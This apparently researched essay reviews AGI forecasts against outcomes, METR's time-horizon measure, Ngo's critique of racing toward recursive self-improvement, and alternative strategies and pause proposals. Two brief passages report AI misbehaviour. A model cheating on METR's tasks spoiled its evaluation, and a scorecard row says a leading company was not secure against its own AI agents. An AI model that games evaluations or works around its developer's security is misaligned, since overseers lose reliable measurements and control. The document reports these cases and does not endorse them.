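| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its revenue running at $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | About $20 billion |
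| Personal-assistant agents appear but few people use them | Mid-2025 | Correct |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | Late 2025 | 0–2 months |
| Coding automation | Early 2026 | "Very on-point" |
| China merges its AI projects and puts computing first | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Basically right |
| Leading company secure against criminals and insiders | Mid-2026 | Not against its own AI agents |

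The scenario's prediction of how far the leading company would be ahead of its rivals matters most to Ngo's argument, and it was wrong in a way that supports him. A company that is ahead by two months or less has much less chance of shutting everyone else out. One reader of the grading doubted that any company was in the lead, since each had become best at different things.

The AI Futures Project estimated in February that its numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. On the software test, the scenario expected a rise from 72% to 85%, and the actual rise was a fifth of that. On coding time horizons, the project's measure of how long a task AI can complete, AI moved at 0.66 times the pace of the project's published curve, which contained a mistake, but 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the underlying model. The overall figure also depends on how you average.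 Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, and counting every prediction equally gives a median pace of 84%.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size the way degrees Celsius do. An extra ten points on a test may be a small improvement at one end of the scale and an enormous one at the other. So "65% of the pace" summarizes several charts and shouldn't be read as a direct measurement of speed.

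*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in August. It also described a simple way to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, which is to subtract one from the factor by which AI speeds up coding and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a factor of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and a factor of 20 when the milestone arrives. The remainder would then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

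This forecast depends less on the starting point than it seems to. Kokotajlo thought the lowest plausible factor for August 2026 was roughly 1.04, and starting there would delay the milestone only until the spring of 2030. Doubling every ten months instead of five would delay it almost as much. The five-month figure comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who the AI Futures Project thinks probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

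In November the forecasters changed their minds again. METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was making overall progress there about 1.7 times as fast, which Lifland and colleagues say is five months ahead of "AI 2027". If half of ordinary progress comes from software and half from more chips, software would have to be improving 2.4 times as fast to produce that. In August, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

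All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to histories that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Counting November as a vindication of "AI 2027" would be generous, because the estimate covers one company and includes METR's guess about how much of the speed-up AI caused. Still, one of the scenario's markers for 2026 was a leading company with annualized revenue of $55 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, which Fortune took from a securities filing, is equivalent to $68 billion a year.

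Kokotajlo's dates have moved considerably. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records his median for the Automated Coder moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. A forecaster who publishes a new date every few months will eventually publish an accurate one. It would therefore be fairer to score the forecast he held a fixed time before the event, such as one year, than whichever version looks best or worst afterwards.

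A harder problem in scoring the November forecast is that it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The AI companies have begun to discuss slowdowns, and Anthropic has announced a small one. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would be reasonable for the forecasters to blame the slowdown and for a critic to say they were wrong.

Forecasters who define their terms carefully still rely a lot on intuition. One reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had not moved closer together, although Kokotajlo's date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was less than two and a half years away. Another forecaster, commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave his own medians relative to theirs, then corrected himself and wrote that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". These people know exactly what they are forecasting, but their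 probabilities still come partly from a feeling about which trends to trust. Ngo's charge about definitions therefore applies to them less than a broader charge about vibes.

Like Kokotajlo and Christiano, Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher with a checkable record. He predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of his main predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of many forecasters. They expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. So Ngo's "almost everyone" is wrong about people who publish forecasts, but it may well be right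 about the much larger number who have chosen a job or given up a plan because they expect AGI soon, since nobody has asked them how they define it.

### The graph

METR's time-horizon graph, which Ngo calls a recruiting tool, comes closer than anything else to measuring his own 2023 definition, at least for software. METR collects software and research tasks, pays skilled people to do them, and records how long they take. AI models then try the same tasks, about eight times each. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a logistic curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In a simple form,

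chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon. When t equals H, the chance is one half. If H is five hours and k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of an hour and a quarter and 20% of the time on tasks of 20 hours. The horizon is the length of the task for a person, and a model may finish it in minutes.

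METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from under three hours to over twelve. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. Part of the recent speed comes from the choice of tasks, since the older set gives a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

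By the summer of 2026, the test could no longer measure the best models well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer. In June METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted the attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

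Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, but going from 30 minutes to five hours requires a lot. Both tenfold increases look the same on the graph.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every person in the study was twice as slow as a typical expert, for example, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the trend would be the same. At one doubling every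 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by only about five months. An error that grows with task length would matter more, and could arise if METR hired better people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that.

None of this shows how well models do other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

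The graph helps draw people into the field. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that recruits for it, interviewed METR's head, Beth Barnes, under the title *The most important graph in AI right now*. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that on some days the whole tech world seemed to be focused on the graph's latest update. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, took the faster trend to suggest a median of three years to AGI. But Ngo's complaint has force here, because no point on the graph is marked as AGI, so anyone who uses it to predict a date has to supply a definition of AGI.

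A measurement can both recruit people and inform them. If METR's graph only ever moved people towards alarm, that would count against it, but *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a move in the other direction. Greenblatt had thought progress in 2025 might be very fast, which could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. METR's first estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was 138 minutes, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. In early 2026 a METR researcher made the opposite mistake, and wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* about a month after making her forecasts for the year. In its August update, the AI Futures Project gives the graph less weight than coding speed-ups, partly because it doesn't know what horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder. People who use the graph for forecasting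 seem to treat it as one imperfect measure among several.

### Ngo's three bets

A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. Building one around the Sun would probably mean taking a planet apart. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that self-replicating machines could dismantle Mercury in about 31 years. So a person could expect superintelligence within days and still refuse to bet on a Dyson sphere by 2028. In "AI 2027", space colonisation starts only around 2030.

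Christiano's version is more useful because it separates the ability to build a Dyson sphere from the construction work. In 2023 Patel asked him when there would be AI capable of building one, and he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. However, this prediction is much harder to score, because nobody could check the ability until the AI had started building.

Self-replicating nanotechnology is a better test for some people. Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence could design molecular machines quickly, perhaps by ordering proteins from an ordinary laboratory. Someone who shares that view and expects superintelligence in 2027 should think there is a real chance of such nanotechnology by 2028, though this doesn't apply to people who expect only automated AI research by then. Ngo would also have to define what counts as self-replicating nanotechnology, because bacteria are already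 tiny machines that copy themselves, and biologists can redesign them.

A brain emulation is a computer simulation detailed enough to behave like a particular brain. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes. AI could greatly speed up the analysis, but people would still have to build the microscopes and slice the brains.

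All three bets are weak tests of who is right, because almost everyone expects no Dyson sphere by 2028. If a believer in early AGI gives it one chance in a thousand and a sceptic gives it one in a million, they will learn almost nothing if there isn't one on New Year's Day 2029. A better test would be whether any leading AI company will have cut its human researchers by half by the end of 2028 while still releasing better models.

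Ngo might say the bets are meant to show that people's talk doesn't match their expectations. If AGI in 2028 makes every ten-year plan pointless, something enormous must happen soon afterwards, and people should be able to say what. That is a reasonable demand, but a fair deadline would be years after AGI arrives. Payment needn't be an obstacle, because one side can pay in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still around on 1 January 2030.

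### A year of theorems

A better test than Dyson spheres came in 2026, though almost nobody had proposed it beforehand. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sixteen months earlier, AI had only just reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics contest for school students.

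It was one of several successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

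To use invented numbers, suppose someone who expected AGI by 2028 would have given such a year a 20% chance, and someone who expected nothing of the kind before 2045 would have given it 1%. The results should then multiply anyone's odds in favour of the earlier date by 20. "AI 2027" deserves little direct credit, since its numerical predictions were mostly about coding, money and chips. But it is no longer plausible that people who expected very fast change were expecting nothing in particular. Their forecast turned out better than that of ordinary mathematicians who thought the Riemann hypothesis would not be settled in their lifetimes.

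Under Ngo's 2023 definition, even a one-hour AGI must beat most experts at most intellectual tasks, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make Claude one. The best AI can now do mathematics that experts spent whole careers failing to do, but in the companies' own research it reliably finishes only tasks of about twelve minutes without help, according to figures Naam collected from OpenAI.

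## What could people do instead, and would it work?

Ngo's June post mostly offers examples rather than plans, naming people who he thinks don't see the future as a contest over recursive self-improvement. His August essays add some principles for deciding what to work on.

### The people he names

Ngo says David Holz, who founded the image-generation company Midjourney in 2021, could have raced to build AGI but declined. Midjourney became profitable within a year without taking investors' money, and was reportedly making $300 million by 2024 (Pillay, 2025). That wouldn't have paid for a race, since Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was more than three times as large. But Inflection, a chatbot company founded a year after Midjourney, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and Holz could probably have raised a similar amount if he had been willing to answer to investors.

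PC Gamer's *One day consoles will have a 'giant AI chip'* quotes Holz as saying "We're not trying to build God" and that Midjourney wants to amplify people's imagination instead. This fits Ngo's description, but Holz was explaining what his product is for, not recalling a decision to turn AGI down. Midjourney has stayed out of the AGI race, but Disney and Universal still sued it for copyright infringement in 2025. Holz is a good example of someone who built a large AI business around a different ambition, but his example is less useful for deciding what to do about the companies that are racing.

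Ngo's other exceptions come from the safety community or its edges. Anna Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Ben Hoffman, who used to work for the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes essays on how institutions mislead themselves and others, including "OpenAI makes humanity less safe" (2017). Michael Vassar is a former president of MIRI who writes little in public. Sahil, who goes by one name, works on "live theory", the idea that AI could make it easy to tailor a theory to each situation instead of applying one theory everywhere. Davidad (David Dalrymple) designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British government programme that aims to have AI systems prove mathematically that their plans are safe, within a stated model of the world.

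These people have no common plan, and Ngo doesn't approve of everything they do. In *What just happened?*, he lists Vassar among influential people who have never published an account of what they got right and wrong.

### Agent foundations

Ngo also names agent foundations researchers. One of their results shows what the field is like. Suppose the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, such as the winner-take-all race, are programs that can read each other's code, and each one's only rule is to cooperate if it can prove that the other will. It seems that the programs would wait for each other forever.

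They don't, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, making it true. The statement is therefore provable by Löb's theorem, and both programs cooperate, provided they have enough time to search.

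Two AI companies that distrust each other could use something like this. But companies can't read each other's intentions as code, and today's models don't make decisions by searching for proofs. A researcher cited for the main theorem in the paper on this result told Ngo that agent foundations has little connection to the AIs companies are now developing, and is only "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Another reader suspected that intelligence is too complicated for a theory like those in physics, so any theory of it must rest on absurd simplifications.

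Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about living things before Darwin. He argued that the best theories explain so much so simply that almost nobody can imagine them in advance. That is true, but people tend to forget the fields where nobody found a simple theory, and Ngo grants that some fields have stayed messy.

Ngo expects other people to build AGI from neural networks without understanding intelligence. He hopes theorists working on agent foundations will understand intelligence well enough to align those systems. He thinks alignment researchers have neglected this possibility because both MIRI and Paul Christiano treated a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build AGI from scratch.

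Jessica Taylor raised the harder problem that conceptual progress, if it is as powerful as Ngo says, should also speed up capabilities. A theory of how neural networks form goals might well help a company train a more capable agent, much as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did. Ngo said she had found a deep gap in his argument that he would need to bridge. He has an intuition that agent foundations helps alignment more than capabilities, but people said the same about RLHF, and he now tells readers to distrust arguments of that form.

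### Rules for people who don't trust their own reasoning

Ngo compares such arguments to timing a stock market bubble. An adviser who says the market is in a bubble, but promises to invest your money on the way up and sell before the crash, is probably fooling himself and is making the bubble bigger. Both cases are difficult because other people's decisions depend on yours.

The main principle in *What just happened?* is to assume you are choosing for many more people than yourself, because others may copy you or reason the same way without ever hearing of you. If you underestimate your influence, you will be careless when your choices matter most.

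For example, suppose 100 researchers who fear AI each receive a job offer from an AI company in the same month. Everyone who accepts brings dangerous AI one day closer. The company has useful safety work for only ten people, and each of the ten does work worth three extra days of preparation. A researcher who considers only his own choice expects a net gain of two days and accepts. If all 100 reason like this, they gain 30 days and lose 100, so someone who chose as if for the whole group would decline.

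But the group does best if ten people accept, which gains 20 days, and that can't happen if everyone follows the same simple rule. Ngo says it is better to apply the principle too much than too little. He accepts that some opportunities will be wasted, because he thinks people who follow the principle are easier to trust. The waste would be serious if the company needed people in those ten jobs to avoid a disaster, as many safety researchers at the companies believe about their own jobs.

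Ngo also wants people to say publicly which beliefs a big decision rests on, then admit when one of those beliefs turns out to be false or announce that their reasons have changed. He wants individuals to do this because nobody in particular has to answer for a group statement. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic wouldn't advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began to push the frontier. He complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over that change. Jacob Coxon left within weeks of the essay, but he objected to racing in general rather than to a broken intention.

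Ngo also thinks that improving the world sometimes requires moving away from money, prestige or power. MIRI, for example, began keeping its research private by default because it worried about speeding up AI capabilities. He gives Christiano and Geoffrey Irving only some credit for leaving AI companies to work in government, since they exchanged one kind of power for another. He also thinks the community confuses altruism with integrity. Sam Bankman-Fried, for instance, was a vegan cryptocurrency billionaire who gave heavily to effective altruist causes, but he went to prison for fraud. Ngo is more impressed by people who criticise the powerful when few others will.

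One reader objected that people can rationalise about integrity too. They can agree that it is vital but disagree about whether it forbids working on AI capabilities or eating meat, and each can choose the version that suits them. Another replied that a rule becomes harder to bend once a group has formed around it, because members have something to lose by dropping it. Someone who judges only by consequences can change his mind whenever his forecasts change, and neither he nor anyone else can easily tell whether the new forecast is honest.

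Ngo recommends research that aims at deep understanding, done by people of high integrity. He would rather researchers try to explain a model's surprising behaviour than ask only whether a technique will work in the short term. Sam Marks objected that good science doesn't rule out questions for being too close to capabilities. Ngo said he didn't want such restrictions either, which was why he preferred "more scientific" to a stricter definition of alignment research.

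### Who would follow them?

Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague kept quiet about its ideas for making models more capable, says nobody earned credit for doing so. He thinks that if the group had worked on those ideas, it would probably have grown, and its members might have become rich and well known. Instead it had trouble keeping people and raising money, at least until its funding increased in 2026. One reader suggested that researchers publish a hash of each idea they hold back, a short code that lets them prove later what they wrote without revealing it now. Another had considered this but found that writing up an idea well enough to prove anything took too much work.

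Kulveit also questioned Ngo's best example of integrity, Daniel Kokotajlo. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, which by his own estimate put about 85% of his family's wealth at risk. But Kulveit argues that a wiser Kokotajlo would never have joined OpenAI, and that hardly anyone would then have listened to him. Similarly, Ngo can work on whatever interests him partly because of the money and reputation he got from OpenAI.

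Ngo agreed that this should make people more sceptical of him and his advice. He gave Kulveit a supporting example: Hoffman made many of these criticisms early, and the wider community mostly ignored him. Ngo said that a disproportionate number of the people he respects most have noticed Hoffman, but admitted that the number is worryingly small. His main answer is that groups that do reward restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small.

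John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought Kulveit's account left out how bad the alternative was. He wrote that he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but he would much rather not die. On this view, turning the job down is not a sacrifice. He treats any pull towards mainstream status as a trap, whether or not AI is involved.

Kulveit replied that he knows perhaps tens of people who can think this way sensibly. He said the others' beliefs shift until the job seems harmless or even helpful, so they never decide to help kill everyone for a pile of money, and cleverer people find more sophisticated reasons for what they believe. Those who force themselves to resist often suffer psychologically, which he thinks makes them worse at research that needs new ideas. He would rather change the incentives than rely on self-sacrifice.

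Kulveit seems to be right about most people, and Ngo largely accepts this, since he says he is trying to improve the best groups rather than the average. A few dozen such people might be enough to start a new school of research, as a small number of rationalists did in the 2000s. But a boycott by them would make no noticeable difference to three companies with more than 26,000 employees.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo on LessWrong, similarly argues that if winning an argument at a company takes half the staff and only 5% agree with you, holding leaders to account may just reveal how little power you have. It suggests pledges that take effect only once enough employees have signed. These could also help with Kulveit's problem, because nobody would have to give up a career alone.

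### The early rationalists

Ngo's model for a small group that thinks clearly is the early rationalist community. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on LessWrong since its early days, reminded him that MIRI was then planning to build a self-improving, friendly AI itself, with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. Dai said that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been paying for that plan.

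Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and not clearly retracted it until much later, and that Taylor, who had worked there, told him MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. Ngo seems to have been at least partly persuaded, because he writes in *What just happened?* that, as he understands it, MIRI tried to build AGI. He defends the plan by arguing that it failed gracefully. Nobody got hurt because MIRI had to solve agent foundations before it built anything, and it never solved them.

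That is an advantage over spending billions of dollars on systems nobody understands. But MIRI's plan was also a very clear case of the one-ring view. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a possible "first-mover effect in superintelligence", in which the first mind to pass some threshold of self-improvement determines what happens to everyone, and MIRI hoped to build that mind. If the clearest thinkers Ngo can point to believed this, clear thinking and a willingness to give up money won't reliably protect people from the one-ring view. They would need an independent reason to doubt that control of RSI decides everything.

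### Plans that don't need a winner

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor give such a reason in their account of AI as "normal technology". They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take that long to rearrange their work around it. They want governments to make society more resilient, so that hospitals, banks and computer networks can cope with accidents and misuse. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because this concentrates power and leaves everyone vulnerable if those few fail.

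However, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* says that their framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Ngo's opponents are worried about that case, so the framework can't settle the dispute with them. Resilience would still be useful if they turned out to be right, but there would be less time to build it.

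Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in 2023. It means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software mathematically proven to have no serious bugs. Better air filters protect people from an engineered virus no matter whose AI designed it. They would help much less against a superintelligence that could choose from many other methods, so the plan works best if AI improves slowly enough for defenders to keep up.

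In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, David Krueger and four colleagues describe how people could lose most of their influence over the world without any AI rebelling or any company pulling ahead. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose these reasons to look after people, and those that replace people fastest outcompete the rest. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this process better than it explains how to stop it, and its suggestions, such as measuring how much influence people still have, are far from a plan.

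The physicist Michael Nielsen questions alignment itself as a goal. He guesses that superintelligence is probably one to three decades away, unless people act strongly to prevent it or a disaster intervenes. He thinks the main danger is what it will allow people to discover. A system that understands the world deeply enough might find an easy way to make a nuclear weapon or a machine that copies itself without limit. Aligning one company's model doesn't help much if somebody else can build a model that will share the recipe. He also argues that alignment speeds up the development of such systems by making AI more pleasant to use and easier to sell. Ngo makes much the same complaint about alignment research. But Nielsen's argument also counts against Ngo's hopes for agent foundations, because even an excellent theory of how to align neural networks would leave the dangerous discoveries just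 as easy to make.

All four proposals offer useful work to people who don't want to control RSI, but most would take a long time. If software improved 68-fold in three years, as in the growth model's fastest case, few of them would be ready. At the slower rates many researchers think possible, they would have a decade or more. Anyone unsure how fast software will improve has good reason to want a fair number of people working on these proposals.

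### Pauses and bans

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would immediately stop the construction and expansion of AI data centres. MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026) lists the bill's conditions for lifting the moratorium: AI must be safe and effective, workers must share in the gains, and data centres must not raise electricity prices or harm communities and the environment. In a Fox News poll that July, 70% of voters opposed having a data centre in their community.

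People can support this bill because of noise or electricity prices without having any opinion on AGI, so support for it doesn't depend on the one-ring view. The bill could still slow RSI if the supply of chips and power limits AI research, though companies might build in other countries instead.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, but it has not become law. The libertarian magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected that the bill would criminalise some of today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on RSI alone, a priority for the next Congress.

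A narrower ban still has to define what it forbids. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, so a law against using AI to build better AI would stop much of their ordinary work, while a law against AI research with no human involvement would allow nearly everything they do now. Amodei's proposed speed limit is an attempt at something in between.

Laws like these treat RSI as extremely important, as the racing companies do. They would also amount to the indirect control Ngo describes if the department enforcing them licenses a single trusted project or takes over the models it shuts down, but not if it can only refuse permission.

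To limit this risk, Buterin proposed in 2025 that industrial AI chips should stop working unless several international bodies approve their use every week. The approval would apply to every chip or to none, so the bodies couldn't switch off everyone except a favourite. In an emergency, they could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. But an army with unregistered chips would gain an enormous advantage during that time, so the scheme relies on finding nearly all of those chips.

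*AI 2040*, a more ambitious plan from the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote "AI 2027", recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that the forecasters give this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Multiplying these estimates gives a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Even with the delay, the economy in the scenario grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, fast enough to double in under 14 months.

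Ngo consulted part-time on the scenario, and the AI Futures Project paid him to write a critique of it. He objects that people in the scenario begin to trust AIs in 2039 and hand over control in 2040, which leaves ordinary citizens no time to understand the change, let alone consent to it. He also thinks the scenario's focus on China encourages the race it is meant to prevent. He expects AI to cause so much political trouble inside both countries that their leaders will become cautious for their own reasons. He therefore argues that domestic rules should come first, since leaders could use a treaty imposed from above to strengthen their power at home.

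*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* doubts that rivals will restrain themselves like this. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a test-ban treaty in 1963, only after the largest nuclear test ever and the Cuban missile crisis. Among AI companies, xAI has shown little sign of copying its more careful competitors. The AI Futures Project considered starting with domestic rules, but thought this would be worse at preventing secret projects and might fail politically because of the race.

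Ngo is more excited about the pause movement than about the rest of the alignment community, because its members have the courage to oppose the companies openly. But he thinks they don't understand politics clearly enough to tell which restrictions would help a dictator. He also rejects the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that a pause will do much more good later and that a voluntary one now may use up the willingness to pause again. Shulman may be right if that willingness is fixed. But if governments and companies need practice at pausing, an early pause could make the next one easier.

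Ngo also thinks it is a mistake for the community to try to convince the American government to take AGI much more seriously, but it is hard to see how a national ban could pass without that. He may fear that officials who come to believe AGI will decide the future will want it for themselves, and a government that had just banned everyone else from building AGI would be well placed to build it. The data centre bill partly avoids this problem because it gives legislators reasons to vote for it that are unrelated to AGI.

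### Has AI made people more capable?

Ngo ends his June post by saying that AI has so far raised "peak human agency". He presumably means that people who use AI well can achieve more than anyone could before.

The people who used AI to solve historical ciphers in the autumn of 2026 are good examples for Ngo, because none of them had to control an AI company to do it. AFP reported in October that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of these ciphers. Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said people had cracked most of it with AI since mid-September. But each cipher can only be solved once, and AFP's headline included the phrase "mixed feelings".

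Young mathematicians have had a worse time. In October 2026, three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written results on 6 October, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so their expectations may have fallen further since.

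The survey measures career prospects, while Ngo is talking about what people can do at their best, so both can be right. A postdoc with a good model may prove theorems this year that nobody could have proved in 2024, and still not find a job. But the most impressive results may come from people with the best access to models. The Riemann proof, for example, came from an Anthropic employee. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, people who lose their jobs also lose influence, since institutions look after those they need. Peak agency could therefore increase while most people become less able to affect what happens to them.

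Holz worries about a subtler loss. At a 2026 science fair for school students, he said the most dangerous outcome would be to build powerful and beautiful things and come to "believe less in the beauty and power of ourselves" (CEOInterviews, *David Holz on AI ethics*). A graduate student who gives up on a hard problem because a model will probably solve it soon has lost some agency in this sense, even if the model would have been an excellent collaborator. Somebody could measure how common this is by going back to the 268 mathematicians in five years and asking what they had tried to prove, as well as whether they still had jobs.
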